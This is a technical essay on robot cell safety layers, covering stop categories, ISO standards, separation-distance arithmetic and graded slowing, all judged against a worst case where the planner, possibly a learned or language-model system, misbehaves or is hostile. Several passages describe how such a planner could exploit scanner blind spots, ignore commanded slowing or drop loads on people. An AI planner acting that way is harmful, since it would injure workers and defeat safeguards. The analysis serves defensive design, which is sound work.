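# Throughput-friendly robot safeguards and the worst case under a misbehaving planner

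## Planners, safety layers and the worst case under a full stop

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that lifts, welds, packs or assembles things in a factory or warehouse. Most of these arms used to work behind fences, but many now share floor space with people who load parts, clear jams or walk past. Without a fence, an arm needs a safety layer to avoid hitting them. This layer consists of the sensors, logic and brakes that can slow or stop the robot whatever its motion software commands. The motion software, called the planner, decides where the arm goes and how fast. It can be a fixed program, a learned policy that turns camera images into movements, or a language-model system that turns a typed request into a list of actions.

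The strictest ordinary arrangement is easy to describe. A sensor detects a person too close to the arm, the robot stops completely (a protective stop), and it stays stopped until somebody walks over, looks, and presses a reset button. If people come close often, this costs a lot of production. So engineers soften it: the robot slows before it stops, or starts again by itself, or keeps moving while a pallet crosses a sensor that would normally halt it. Each softening adds an assumption to the ones that the strict version already makes. Judging the additions requires a baseline, namely what a full stop with manual reset delivers when the planner is broken or hostile, and what it already takes for granted. (It takes a fair amount for granted.)

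### The controller and the part that can overrule it

A robot's ordinary controller takes targets from the planner, works out joint movements and drives the motors. It is large, its makers update it often, and nobody has put a credible number on how often it does something dangerous. A smaller part beneath it is safety-rated, meaning that its maker has built and assessed it to a stated probability of dangerous failure. This part reads its own inputs, compares them with limits a technician has set, and cuts power to the motors when the arm crosses a limit, without needing a message from the planner.

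Universal Robots (2018), a Danish maker of small robot arms, for example, lists safety functions for its UR3, UR5 and UR10 that monitor limits on the position, speed and torque of each joint, on the position, speed and force of the tool, and on the momentum and power of the whole arm. If the arm crosses any of these limits, the safety system cuts drive power. Two microprocessors in the safety controller check the inputs and the logic. The ordinary controller normally keeps the arm within the limits, so an inspector validates a limit by trying to drive the arm past it and confirming that the arm stays within it.

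A 2020 draft of the robot safety standard from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, distinguishes the control program from the task program. The control program is the fixed set of instructions that comes with the robot, and users normally don't change it. The task program defines the particular job, and the user or the integrator (the firm that assembles the cell) writes it. The planner is part of the task program. The draft counts "algorithm(s) with sensor data" as one way of programming a task, which could include a neural network.

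The safety layer has to be independent of the planner, though, and one prototype lacked that independence. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a system at NIST, the US measurement institute, that tracked people with laser scanners and stopped a robot when they came too near. The safety computer got the robot's position from a task running on the robot's own controller, and it sent the stop command to a background task on that same controller. The researchers blamed the low priority of those tasks for the system's slow reactions. A program that took up too much of the controller's processing time could presumably have delayed its own stop. NIST built the system to test a draft formula and said it was unfit for real use, but a safety monitor added to the computer that runs the planner has the same weakness.

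### Why a planner may misbehave

Planners misbehave mostly for mundane reasons. Someone confuses millimetres with metres, a part sits ten centimetres from where the program expects it, or a learned policy meets a scene unlike anything in its training data. An intruder can also take over the machine that issues the commands. The safety layer cannot distinguish these causes and does not need to, so here a misbehaving planner means one that may send any command its interface allows, whether through fault, error or intent. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, notes that an unsafe movement, unlike harmful text, acts on the physical world at once and may have irreversible results.

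A planner can misbehave simply because a camera stops updating. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T from Nvidia, on tabletop tasks with a simulated arm, making one camera at a time go black or freeze on its last frame. With working cameras, π0.5 finished 95.3% of its episodes and never drove a joint past its speed limit. With the camera that overlooks the scene frozen from the start, at least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 85.3% of episodes, and the contact force stayed above 100 N for at least five steps, about a quarter of a second, in 36.7%. When the same camera went black instead, those figures were 0% and 1.3%. Both faults caused the models to fail at the task, but freezing did so more often.

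With the wrist camera frozen, both models' commands pointed in almost exactly the normal direction for the first twenty steps, about one second. Between steps 50 and 79, they were unrelated to the normal ones. A monitor that checked the planner's output for signs of a problem would have detected nothing at first and then had very little time to act.

Suh and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real WidowX, a small research arm, putting a block in a bowl. With the scene camera black, it succeeded in nine of ten trials, but in two of those nine the arm touched something it should not have. Ten trials per condition is few, and the real arm did not consistently reproduce the simulated drift towards the joint limits. No person stood near either arm. More importantly, the simulator let the joints run past their limits and only recorded that they had. An arm with monitored joint speeds, like the ones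 Universal Robots describes, would have cut the power the first time a limit was exceeded. The experiment shows that an ordinary fault, without any malice, can make a current planner send commands that only a separate safety layer would block.

### Stop categories, performance levels and the 2025 standard

IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machinery, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes drive power immediately and leaves the brakes to stop the arm. A category 1 stop uses the motors to slow the arm under control, then removes power once the arm is still. A category 2 stop slows the arm in the same way but leaves the power on. Because a powered robot could move again, a category 2 stop needs a safety function to check that it stays still, which ISO calls monitored standstill.

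A category 2 stop is convenient because the arm holds its position and its load, and the program can resume where it left off. It depends on more equipment than a category 0 stop does, since the drives have to work to brake the arm.

Performance levels, defined in ISO 13849-1, grade the reliability of a safety function from a to e. Level d, the usual one for robots, allows between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. Universal Robots rates its protective stop at level d, with 3.15 dangerous failures per ten million hours, or one in about 360 years of continuous running. The scanner that triggers the stop has its own failure rate, which the integrator must add to that of the stop. ISO 13849-1 also defines "categories", which describe the circuit and are unrelated to stop categories. In category 3, a single fault does not disable the safety function. In category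 2, the circuit tests itself at intervals, and a fault can go undetected until the next test.

These rates cover failures of the safety equipment, but not mistakes in setting it up, such as mounting a scanner too high or entering the wrong limit.

The standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and new editions of both its parts came out in February 2025. Part 1, on the robot itself, now has clauses on monitoring speed limits and on limiting stopping time and stopping distance (ISO, 2025). An annex on how to measure the last two is normative, which means binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the finished cell and includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification on robots that work alongside people. Its annex on separation distance is normative, but the one with limits for force and pressure on the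 human body is only informative. ISO also dropped the phrase "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be validated as collaborative, not an arm. Similarly, an arm has no worst case until someone has decided what it holds, how fast it goes and where people walk.

The old edition required level d and architecture category 3 for nearly every safety function. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by the safety engineer Matthias Umbreit, the new edition sets a default level for each function: c for the emergency stop, and d for both the protective stop and a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer may depart from a default after a fuller risk assessment. The article calls the annex with these levels informative, but ISO's table of contents marks it normative. Both parts have been harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery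 Directive since 7 September 2026, so a cell built to them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover.

ISO 10218 covers three kinds of shared work between people and robots. In hand-guided control, a person steers the arm. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch people, but only gently. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot adjusts its speed or stops according to its measured distance from people. A full stop with manual reset is the simplest form of this method.

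### Two bounds

"How safe is this cell?" usually gets an answer in averages, such as so many incidents per million hours with the planner it has today. The answer expires when someone replaces the planner, and it was never any good against a planner that someone has taken over. What one wants instead is a maximum. Let P be the set of all command sequences that the planner's interface allows, and let H be everything people might do within the stated assumptions about them. Two quantities then describe the worst case:

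The severity bound is the maximum contact speed, force or energy that a person experiences in one event, over all p in P and all h in H.

Frequency bound = the maximum, over all p in P, of the number of hazardous events per hour.

A hazardous event here is one in which a person and a moving robot make contact, or are so close that only the safety layer prevents it. Whether speed, force or energy matters most depends on the injury. Speed matters most when the arm pushes someone who can step back, but when it clamps a hand against a table, the force does the damage for as long as the arm presses.

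Some severity bound always exists, because motors have a top speed. The interesting question is whether the bound is planner-independent, meaning that it holds for every planner, given stated assumptions about sensors, brakes and people. The designer can compute a planner-independent bound without knowing anything about the planner, and doesn't have to recompute it when a neural network replaces a fixed program.

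The maximum also ranges over timing. Suppose a scanner has a blind spot that somebody occupies for a few seconds a day. An erratic planner will hardly ever make its worst movement in those seconds, but a hostile planner with a camera can wait for them. Calling such an accident a remarkable coincidence therefore only describes how rare it would be under a planner that isn't trying to cause harm, and doesn't affect either bound.

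### The separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest acceptable gap between the robot and a person. The robot must be able to stop before the person reaches it, so this distance is how much the two can close the gap while the robot is still coming to rest. Suppose the robot moves at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a, and the person walks at speed v_h. Let t_r be the time between the person reaching this distance and the robot starting to brake.

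During the reaction time the robot carries on at full speed and covers v·t_r. Then it brakes, which takes a time v/a and covers v²/(2a), since its average speed while braking is v/2. The person walks through both phases and covers v_h(t_r + v/a). Finally there is an allowance C, for an arm stretched out ahead of the body and for errors in measuring where anybody is. The sum is

R = v·t_r + v_h(t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

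Szabo and colleagues used the same expression, with the same braking time and braking distance, when the technical specification was still a draft. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the published version as Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr. The first three terms are the contributions of the person, the robot's reaction and the robot's braking. C is how far a body part can intrude before the sensor responds, and Zd and Zr are the position errors for the person and the robot. The C in the shorter formula combines these last three terms. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) gives guidance on applying the specification's method, using observer systems outside the robot for the monitoring.

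One example cell, with invented figures, will serve from here on. The robot's full speed is 2.0 m/s and its reduced speed 0.5 m/s. It brakes at 4 m/s², the reaction time is 0.2 s, people walk at 1.6 m/s, and C is 0.2 m. (The reduced speed is twice the 250 mm/s ceiling on the standard's function of that name. Here it just means a slower working speed that the integrator picked.)

| Term | At 2.0 m/s | At 0.5 m/s |
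|---|---|---|
| Robot during reaction, v·t_r | 0.40 m | 0.10 m |
| Person, v_h(t_r + v/a) | 1.12 m | 0.52 m |
| Robot while braking, v²/(2a) | 0.50 m | 0.03 m |
| Allowance, C | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance, R | 2.22 m | 0.85 m |

The person accounts for half the distance at full speed and for more than half at reduced speed. Better brakes help mainly because they give the person less time to walk. The robot and person together close 3.6 m every second, so each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.36 m to the zone. NIST measured 0.251 s for detection and 0.113 s for the robot's response on its testbed. Those delays would increase the example cell's zone from 2.22 m to 2.81 m.

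The formula has no term for the direction of travel because it assumes the robot is always heading straight at the person. Szabo and colleagues noted a drawback of this in their own set-up, where the robot stayed stopped even while the person was walking away. The benefit is that the calculation does not depend on the planner's choice of path, since no path lets the arm approach faster than straight on at v.

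### What a full stop already takes for granted

If the inputs are right, the severity bound for contact with the moving arm is zero under any planner, because the robot stops while the person is still 0.2 m away. If an input is wrong, the stop comes late, and the same equations give the speed left at contact. The next table shows the effect of breaking one assumption at a time, with the trigger kept at 2.22 m and contact counted only after the error has used up the whole 0.2 m allowance.

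| What is actually true | Distance needed | Robot speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 2.22 m | already at rest |
| Person moves at 2.0 m/s | 2.50 m | 0.15 m/s |
| Person runs at 2.5 m/s | 2.85 m | 0.61 m/s |
| Reaction takes 0.4 s | 2.94 m | 0.99 m/s |
| Brakes manage only 2 m/s² | 3.52 m | 1.04 m/s |
| Robot is moving at 3.0 m/s | 3.45 m | 1.68 m/s |
| Sensor misses the person | no distance suffices | 2.0 m/s |

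A faster walker worsens the result only slightly, while weak brakes and slow electronics worsen it more. NIST took 2.0 m/s as its worst-case walking speed, from ISO 13855, the standard on positioning safeguards. If the system fails to detect a person, the calculation no longer applies, and only the arm's top speed limits the severity.

The 3.0 m/s row is the one a planner can cause with an ordinary command. The distance formula contains v, so if v is just the speed in today's program, the distance depends on the planner. To make a full stop planner-independent, either the safety layer must enforce the 2.0 m/s with a monitored limit, or the designer must compute R from the fastest the motors can go. A better scanner can't replace either measure.

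Braking has a milder version of the same problem. An outstretched arm holding a heavy part takes longer to stop than a folded, empty one, and the planner chooses both the posture and the part. So a has to be the worst value over all postures and loads the planner can reach, not an average from a few convenient test runs.

NIST tested the formula on a real robot arm, which moved back and forth over about two metres while the team pushed a mannequin on wheels towards it. To estimate the parameters, they first triggered stops with a light beam that responds in 0.3 ms, so almost all the delay came from the robot, and recorded where the arm came to rest from speeds up to 2.0 m/s. The stopping distance rose with speed as the formula predicts, with a linear and a quadratic term, and a fit to the data gave the 0.113 s response and a deceleration of 5 m/s². Repeating the runs with the laser scanners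 gave the 0.251 s. In the validation tests, the robot stopped in time at 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, but at 2.0 m/s it had not fully stopped when the mannequin reached the contact threshold.

Szabo and colleagues suggest that errors in the mannequin's measured position were the cause. Their published calculations show another possible cause. The contact threshold was 1.15 m, with 0.9 m around the person and 0.25 m around the robot, but the worked stopping distances include only the 0.9 m. If the running software did the same, its stopping distances were always 0.25 m too short, though there might have been enough slack at the lower speeds to hide the error. Either way, the team had measured everything, and the robot still overshot at the speed where it would hurt a person most because distances were not accounted for correctly.

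The NIST report also describes problems with detection. One person can block the scanner's view of another person approaching. The team wrote software that found these blind spots but had not yet connected it to the part that stopped the robot. Their tracker also recorded the cell's fixed objects once and then ignored those locations, so after someone moved a conveyor, a person could walk in undetected through the spot where it had stood. Planners don't cause these problems, but a planner with its own cameras could exploit them.

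### Which stopping time?

The 2018 Universal Robots document supports two answers to how long the robot takes to stop. Pressing the emergency stop starts two safety functions together. One commands all joints to slow down and removes power when they stand still, which realistically takes at most about 300 ms for the UR3 and 400 ms for the larger arms. The other is a timer that cuts the power after 524 ms regardless. If all joint monitoring failed at the same moment, with the arm at maximum speed, nothing would slow the arm until the timer ran out, and the whole stop could take 1,250 ms, which is the certified worst case.

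Universal Robots leaves the choice to the integrator and says the typical recommendation is to use the protective stop's time, the realistic one. In the example cell, with 0.2 s for the sensor and even braking once braking begins, a 400 ms stop needs a separation of 1.96 m. The 1,250 ms stop, in which the arm doesn't begin to slow for 524 ms, needs 4.69 m, and few factories would give up that much floor. But if the integrator sets the zone at 1.96 m and the longer stop happens, the robot and person meet 0.34 s after the stop signal, before the timer has run out and while the arm is still moving at 2.0 m/s.

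The bigger zone would roughly halve the rate of dangerous failures, from 3.15 per ten million hours for the protective stop to 1.6 for the timer function. The timer function's rate is 0.44, a sevenfold improvement, only if failures of the emergency stop's electrical contacts are left out. Since the full count gives only a twofold improvement, the usual recommendation looks reasonable, but it does change what the bound means. With 400 ms, the robot stops in time under every planner, except during certain very rare hardware failures. Unlike an exception such as "unless somebody runs", this one has a quantified rate. The bound is still planner-independent, since no command listed in the interface makes the joint monitoring fail.

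### What the planner can still do

Even when the strict cell works as intended, with a monitored speed limit, an accurate safety distance, a full stop and a manual reset, a misbehaving planner has considerable freedom to act.

During a protective stop, the planner may still be able to open the gripper, because the stop applies only to what the designer has connected to it. In IBF Solutions' table, the stop ends the hazardous functions "intended to be controlled by the protective devices". Universal Robots lists only the arm, its joints and its tool point as under control, plus some signals that an integrator may wire to other equipment. If the gripper is wired to an ordinary output, the planner can release a part above the hands of somebody who has walked up to a correctly stopped robot. A load that falls one metre lands at 4.4 m/s, more than twice the arm's permitted speed, so in such a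 cell the falling load determines the worst-case severity. The planner doesn't have to be malicious to drop a part. When Suh and colleagues blacked out the wrist camera after the gripper had closed, the versions of π0.5 and GR00T that had no reading of the arm's own position dropped the object in 28.7% and 42.7% of episodes, respectively. The new ISO 10218 calls for a normal stop that doesn't release the load by accident, but a normal stop is the kind used at the end of a shift, not a protective stop.

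The arm can throw things. A compact part released at 2.0 m/s from a height of 1.5 m lands about 1.1 m away, inside the 2.22 m zone, though it may bounce or roll further. The arm can also shove a trolley or a stack of boxes at someone outside the zone, whose presence correctly doesn't trigger the scanner.

A misbehaving planner can misuse whatever tool the robot carries. A spindle that keeps spinning or a torch that stays lit is as dangerous on a stationary arm as on a moving one, and a safety layer that monitors only joints cannot shut off either. ISO's Part 2 has clauses on stopping associated equipment and on protective devices for tools, so a careful integrator will have dealt with this. The standard does not cover some loads, including molten metal and acids.

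A misbehaving planner can also make work for people. If it jams a part every ten minutes, or deliberately trips a speed limit that often, someone has to come to the robot every ten minutes. The reset button limits how often this can happen. After each stop the arm stays still until a person presses the button, so there can be no more stops per hour than there are presses, and people who have pressed it many times in a morning tend to call maintenance. The planner can therefore influence the number of stops but cannot set it. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 incidents between people and robots in which unexpected activation accounted for over 60%, which is a decent argument for having a person decide when the arm moves again. This requirement also means that a cell on a busy aisle can spend much of its day waiting for someone to come over.

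## Graded slowing and whether the robot must obey it

Many of the people who stop a robot on a busy aisle are only walking past or reaching for a bin two metres away. Graded slowing is the usual remedy. The scanner monitors two zones instead of one. The arm slows when someone enters the outer zone, called the warning field, and stops when they enter the inner zone, called the protective field. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues, 2021) describes the common three-colour version, in which the robot runs at full speed while the person is in the green area, slows in the yellow and stops in the red. If a passer-by turns away in the yellow area, the robot loses a little speed but doesn't stop, so nobody has to walk over and press reset.

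Whether this keeps the worst case where it was depends on which part of the machine does the slowing.

### One approach, step by step

In the example cell, the arm moves at 2.0 m/s normally and 0.5 m/s at reduced speed. It brakes at 4 m/s², the reaction time is 0.2 s, and people walk at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the protective field reaches 0.85 m, the separation distance for reduced speed, and a person and the arm move straight toward each other. Slowing from 2.0 to 0.5 m/s takes 0.375 s, so the warning field has to begin at least 2.64 m out.

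| Time | Gap | Arm speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.64 m | 2.0 m/s | Person enters the warning field |
| 0.20 s | 1.92 m | 2.0 m/s | Arm begins to slow |
| 0.58 s | 0.85 m | 0.5 m/s | Arm reaches reduced speed as the person enters the protective field |
| 0.78 s | 0.43 m | 0.5 m/s | Arm begins to brake for the stop |
| 0.90 s | 0.20 m | 0 m/s | Arm is at rest |

The stop succeeds only because the arm had already slowed to 0.5 m/s when the person reached 0.85 m. In many cells, ordinary software slows the arm. The planner, or the controller it runs on, receives the scanner's signal and requests a slower motion.

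### Courtesy, command and enforcement

The cautious design keeps the protective field at 2.22 m, enough for a stop from full speed, and puts the warning field outside it. Safety then doesn't depend on the planner slowing the arm when someone enters the warning field. If the planner doesn't slow it, the arm brakes from 2.0 m/s when the person reaches 2.22 m and comes to rest with 0.2 m to spare, exactly as it would without a warning field. But slowing the arm brings very little benefit either. The protective field is as large as before, so people walk into it just as often, unless seeing the arm slow turns some of them back. The stops are gentler on the gearbox, but that isn't why people add a warning field.

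The throughput gain comes from shrinking the protective field to 0.85 m. Around a robot small enough to treat as a point, this reduces the floor area that triggers a stop from 15.5 to 2.3 square metres. In a design one might call commanded slowing, the smaller field relies on the planner to have slowed the arm before a person reaches it. If the planner doesn't, the person and the arm close the usable 0.65 m (the field less its 0.2 m allowance) at 3.6 m/s in 0.18 s, before the brakes come on at 0.2 s. The arm therefore hits the person at 2.0 m/s, the same speed as if the scanner had been switched off, even though the scanner, the stop circuit and the brakes all worked to specification. If the planner slows the arm only to 1.0 m/s, the arm makes contact at 0.79 m/s.

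COVR's test protocol *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications* requires that the robot always be able to stop completely before contact. Commanding the planner to slow the robot meets this requirement only while the planner follows the command.

A planner that nearly always slows the robot can still be far too unreliable for a safety function. If it fails to slow in one approach out of ten thousand, and people approach 200 times a day, there will be an average of one full-speed encounter every fifty days. That is about 800 times the rate that performance level d permits for a safety function. This estimate assumes that failures are accidental, whereas a hostile planner would slow down on every approach until the one it targeted.

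In the third design, a safety-rated monitor enforces the slowing. Once someone is in the warning field, the monitor compares the arm's measured speed with 0.5 m/s and stops the arm if it is going faster. The planner can still ignore the request, but all it achieves is a stop. The monitor can't apply the lower limit at the instant of entry, though, because an obedient arm is also still doing 2.0 m/s at that instant and would trip it every time. It has to wait, and while it waits a disobedient arm and the person close 3.6 m every second. For a wait of t_d, the warning field must reach

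W = R(v) + (v + v_h)·t_d

where R(v) is the separation distance at full speed. If enforcement starts 0.5 s late, W is 2.22 + 1.80 = 4.02 m.

| Design | Protective field | Warning field | If the planner ignores the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | 2.22 m | anything beyond that | arm at rest before contact |
| Commanded | 0.85 m | 2.64 m | contact at 2.0 m/s |
| Enforced after 0.5 s | 0.85 m | 4.02 m | arm at rest before contact |

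Enforcing the slowdown restores a bound that holds whatever the planner does, but it takes more floor space. The slow zone covers about 51 square metres, more than three times the area that stops the robot in the strict cell. This is a good trade-off in an open hall where people seldom come within a metre of the arm, but beside a narrow aisle where someone is always three metres away, the arm would run at a quarter of its speed all day.

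Enforced slowing also assumes that the warning field's sensor, wiring and logic have the same rating as the stop, because the field is then a safeguard. Courtesy slowing can send the warning signal over an ordinary wire, since safety does not depend on it.

The other assumption is that everybody crosses the whole warning field on the way in. Put a door 2.5 m from the arm and this fails. With the usual obedient program, somebody who comes through the door and walks straight at the robot finds it at rest with a gap of 0.19 m, so an acceptance test would look fine. With a planner that ignores the warning, the same person meets the arm after 0.64 s, slightly before either field has got the brakes on, and the contact speed is 2.0 m/s again. (Zones that vary with the arm's measured speed can avoid the long run-up, by keeping the protective field large until the arm really is slow.)

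Slowing can also be continuous. Pupa and colleagues put a scaling layer between the planner and the arm. At each control step, it multiplies the planned speed by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that keeps every link's speed towards the person below the limit from the ISO formula. This would contain a misbehaving planner if the layer ran on safety-rated hardware and the planner couldn't bypass it. However, if a person suddenly appears at close range, there may be no suitable factor. Pupa and colleagues state that one always exists because 0 is always allowed, but the same calculation also limits how fast the joints may decelerate, and an arm at full speed can't reach zero in one step. When no factor satisfies both limits, something else has to stop the arm.

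### What Universal Robots' half second covers

Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* describes a commercial version of enforced slowing. The safety system holds two sets of limits, normal and reduced. It switches to the reduced set when an external input goes low, for instance because a scanner's warning field is occupied. The switch affects all the arm's monitored limits, including stopping time and stopping distance, except joint torque. It takes effect "within 500 ms of the triggering input".

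The table also contains the sentence "Reduced is not a safety function", and the next sentence explains that reduced is a way of setting the parameters of safety functions. For example, the limit on tool speed is a safety function at level d, and the reduced input gives it a lower value to enforce, whatever the planner commands. The protection depends on the configured values. If an integrator leaves the reduced tool speed equal to the normal one, the input changes nothing, but the robot will still report that its reduced settings are active.

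The 500 ms runs from the signal's arrival at the robot's input until the reduced settings are in force, so it excludes the scanner's own response time. When the settings come into force, an arm that has not slowed in response to the warning may still be moving at full speed. The safety system then has to stop it, which takes the robot's response time plus, in the example cell, half a second of braking. The 4.02 m already accounts for all these times.

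Suppose an integrator takes the figure to mean that the arm is slow half a second after the signal. He splits the cell's 0.2 s reaction time evenly between scanner and robot, so he adds 0.1 s for the scanner to the half second and allows 0.6 s at 3.6 m/s. He then adds the 0.85 m protective field and draws the warning field at 3.01 m, which is a metre too short. Nobody will notice the error as long as the planner obeys the signal, but if it doesn't, the arm makes contact at about 1.7 m/s.

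In the example cell, an obedient arm takes 0.1 s to respond and 0.375 s to slow down, so a monitor that waited much less than half a second would keep stopping planners that had complied.

The robot has an output that signals "reduced active" to other equipment. Universal Robots specifies that this output changes when the reduced settings are active "or initiated", so it can change up to half a second before the limits apply. If an integrator used it to shrink the scanner's protective field from 2.22 to 0.85 m, the system could rely on commanded slowing for that half second, even though its parts are safety-rated.

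The table also lists a tolerance of 50 mm/s on tool speed, so a limit of 0.5 m/s might let 0.55 m/s through, which needs a field of 0.89 m. The speed limit applies to the elbow and the tool point, on the grounds that nothing between them can move faster than they do. *On the improvement of the combination of Power and Force Limiting* (Manzardo and Vidoni, 2025) proves this for a straight link, along which velocity changes linearly from one end to the other. It doesn't hold for anything that sticks out beyond the end, such as a bar the planner has decided to pick up. If the arm swings about its base with the tool point one metre out and moving at 0.5 m/s, the tip of a bar that extends half a metre further moves at 0.75 m/s.

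### Monitoring the ramp

Most of the extra floor space in the enforced design comes from the monitor's wait. During the wait, the safety layer cannot detect whether the arm is slowing, so the designer has to assume it isn't. A design whose monitor checked the slowing as it happened could use less space.

IEC 61800-5-2, the standard for motor drives with built-in safety functions, describes functions for stopping and slowing a motor. Safe torque off, safe stop 1 and safe stop 2 correspond to stop categories 0, 1 and 2, and Universal Robots uses safe stop 2 for its protective stop. Safely limited speed keeps the motor below a set speed. A drive can supervise a slowdown with a timer or by monitoring the ramp. With a timer, the drive brakes and the safety part acts when the time is up, regardless of what has happened in the meantime. Universal Robots' emergency stop uses a 524 ms timer of this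 kind. With ramp monitoring, the safety part continuously lowers its speed limit along the intended deceleration and stops the motor as soon as the measured speed exceeds that limit.

The next table gives the warning field that each method needs in the example cell, for a brisk slowdown and a gentle one. It assumes that the arm starts to brake 0.1 s after the monitor finds a fault and then always decelerates at 4 m/s².

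| What the monitor checks | Slowing at 4 m/s² | Slowing at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final limit, when slowing should be over | 3.93 m | 5.28 m |
| The speed along the whole ramp | 2.64 m | 3.71 m |

With a monitored ramp and brisk slowing, the warning field shrinks to 2.64 m, the same distance that commanded slowing needed with a trusted planner. If the arm never begins to slow, the monitor catches the fault within the first tenth of a second, while the person is still far away. If the arm slows for a while and then stops slowing, it has less speed left to lose. The distance needed when the arm follows the slowing command is therefore also enough when it doesn't.

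In practice the limit must be slightly above the intended speed, or vibration and a heavy load would trip it, and this slack adds some distance. The arm must also be able to follow the ramp with its heaviest part at full stretch. Universal Robots lists no ramp check for the change to reduced settings, only the limits that apply at the end, so a cell that relies on the 500 ms should use the longer distance.

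### What slowing has gained over stopping

*Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) gives the most informative comparison of stopping and slowing. A KUKA LBR iiwa, a light arm with seven joints, moved objects back and forth while a person occasionally reached in to replace one. A depth camera and pose-estimation software located the person's head, arms and trunk. The arm's full speed was 1 m/s. Its reduced speed was 0.42 m/s, which the researchers calculated would keep an impact to the chest within the limits of ISO/TS 15066. The simplest setup stopped the arm whenever the person came within about 1.97 m of its base. The most permissive slowed the arm when any tracked body part came within 1.33 m of its moving links, and stopped it only when the head came within 0.60 m.

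The robot did the task twenty times under each arrangement. *Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024), a set of lecture slides by one of the researchers, gives the times: 267 s with the stop zone, 257 s with speed and separation monitoring, 256 s with power and force limiting, and 228 s with the combination of slowing and stopping. With nobody in the way, the task took 154 s. People therefore added 113 s when the robot used the stop zone, and the combination cut that delay by 39 s, about a third.

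Not all of this comes from slowing. The slide's labels are terse, but the 257 s seems to belong to an arm that stopped according to tracked body parts, without a slow phase. In that case better tracking saved ten seconds, and the other 29 came from slowing together with permission to touch everything except the head. The 256 s deserves more attention than it gets. If it stands for an arm that simply kept to 0.42 m/s throughout, as it appears to, then an arm that is always slow was faster over the whole task than one that stopped at a generous distance, and only 12% slower than the best arrangement. A permanent monitored limit needs no warning field and no half second, and it holds for every planner. (It does still need something to protect the head.)

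In Svarny and colleagues' system, ordinary software commanded the slowing by stretching the planned motion in time. They state that the whole chain was not safety-rated and could perform only a category 2 stop. Based on their figures for reaction and braking, an arm that stayed at 1 m/s until the 0.60 m threshold would reach the person at about 0.68 m/s. In the fastest arrangement, the head triggers the stop, and ISO/TS 15066 does not allow a moving arm to touch the head.

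*Speed and Separation Monitoring using on-robot Time-of-Flight laser-ranging sensor arrays*, by Kumar, Arora and Sahin (2019), compared ways of measuring the distance between a person and a robot. They fastened three rings of laser range sensors to a Universal Robots UR10 arm. The robot packed ten products into a box, running at full speed, slowing to half speed or stopping depending on how near a person was. They did 45 runs in all, recording the person's movements and playing them back to the robot for the other sensing methods so that the interruptions were the same for each. Sensors on the arm gave higher productivity than a flat laser scanner at its base. The scanner doesn't measure the arm's position, so its thresholds have to include the arm's 0.82 m reach, and the robot slowed at 1.92 m instead of 1.1 m.

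All of those runs used slowing, so the experiment doesn't show how much slowing gains over stopping. The slowing was again commanded, since the software set a "speed fraction" through the robot's ordinary interface. The version with fixed thresholds stopped the arm at 0.5 m. Kumar and colleagues' formula for a variable threshold gives about 1.47 m when arm and person both move at top speed, so the fixed threshold makes sense only for an arm that has already slowed.

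More recent measurements show smaller gains. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, a 2025 paper on camera-based zones, reports an operational efficiency of 61.8% when the robot stopped immediately, 66.7% when it first slowed in an outer zone, and 64.5% when an optimiser also smoothed the changes of speed. The rate of avoided collisions was 98% in all three cases, which suggests that slowing first did not make the robot less safe in those trials. But one failure in fifty is far too many for a safeguard, and the paper's description of this as a safe environment is hard to accept.

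Manzardo and Vidoni simulated a robot that reacts just early enough to slow to a speed at which contact is tolerable, whereas earlier work had allowed time for a complete stop. In the best of four cases, the change cut a UR5e's average cycle from 12.2 to 10 s and its stops from six to none. In the two cases with a slower robot, the cycle shortened by less than 2%. Even in the fast cases, the arm's top speed was 0.39 m/s, below the speed that Svarny and colleagues already considered safe for contact, so the result is little evidence about an arm at 2 m/s. The method also computes the dangerous region along the arm's intended path, so the region is wrong if the planner leaves that path.

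Slowing also reduces throughput. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) argues that speed reductions lengthen robot cycles considerably, and trains a model to predict them so that a scheduler can take them into account. This is harmless if a monitor enforces the slowing, but if slowing is only commanded, software under pressure to avoid it could also discover that it can ignore the command. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) found that stop zones that move with the arm added 11% to production time, less than distance-based slowing did.

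*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a method for choosing a protective field's radius and the robot's speed cap together. A camera records where people walk around the cell. Software then replays this traffic for fields of different radii, each with the highest speed its radius permits, and counts the stops. Larger fields cause more stops, while smaller ones require a lower speed cap, so the method recommends the combination that loses the least time. People may walk differently past a faster robot than they did when they were recorded, which could make the results less accurate. But the approach suits a permanent cap well, and if a safety-rated monitor holds the arm to that cap, the planner can't override it.

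### The 0.25 m/s rule and heavy arms

So far a slow arm has counted as safe, or nearly so. The traditional limit is 0.25 m/s, the maximum for the ISO reduced-speed function. Universal Robots applies it when someone is teaching the robot a motion by hand. That person may hold an enabling switch, which allows movement only in its middle position, so the arm stops if they let go or clench. An operator can raise the speed with a slider, but the next press of the switch resets it to 0.25 m/s. At that speed, someone watching the arm from half a metre away has two seconds to step aside, and the separation distance in the example cell would be 0.68 m.

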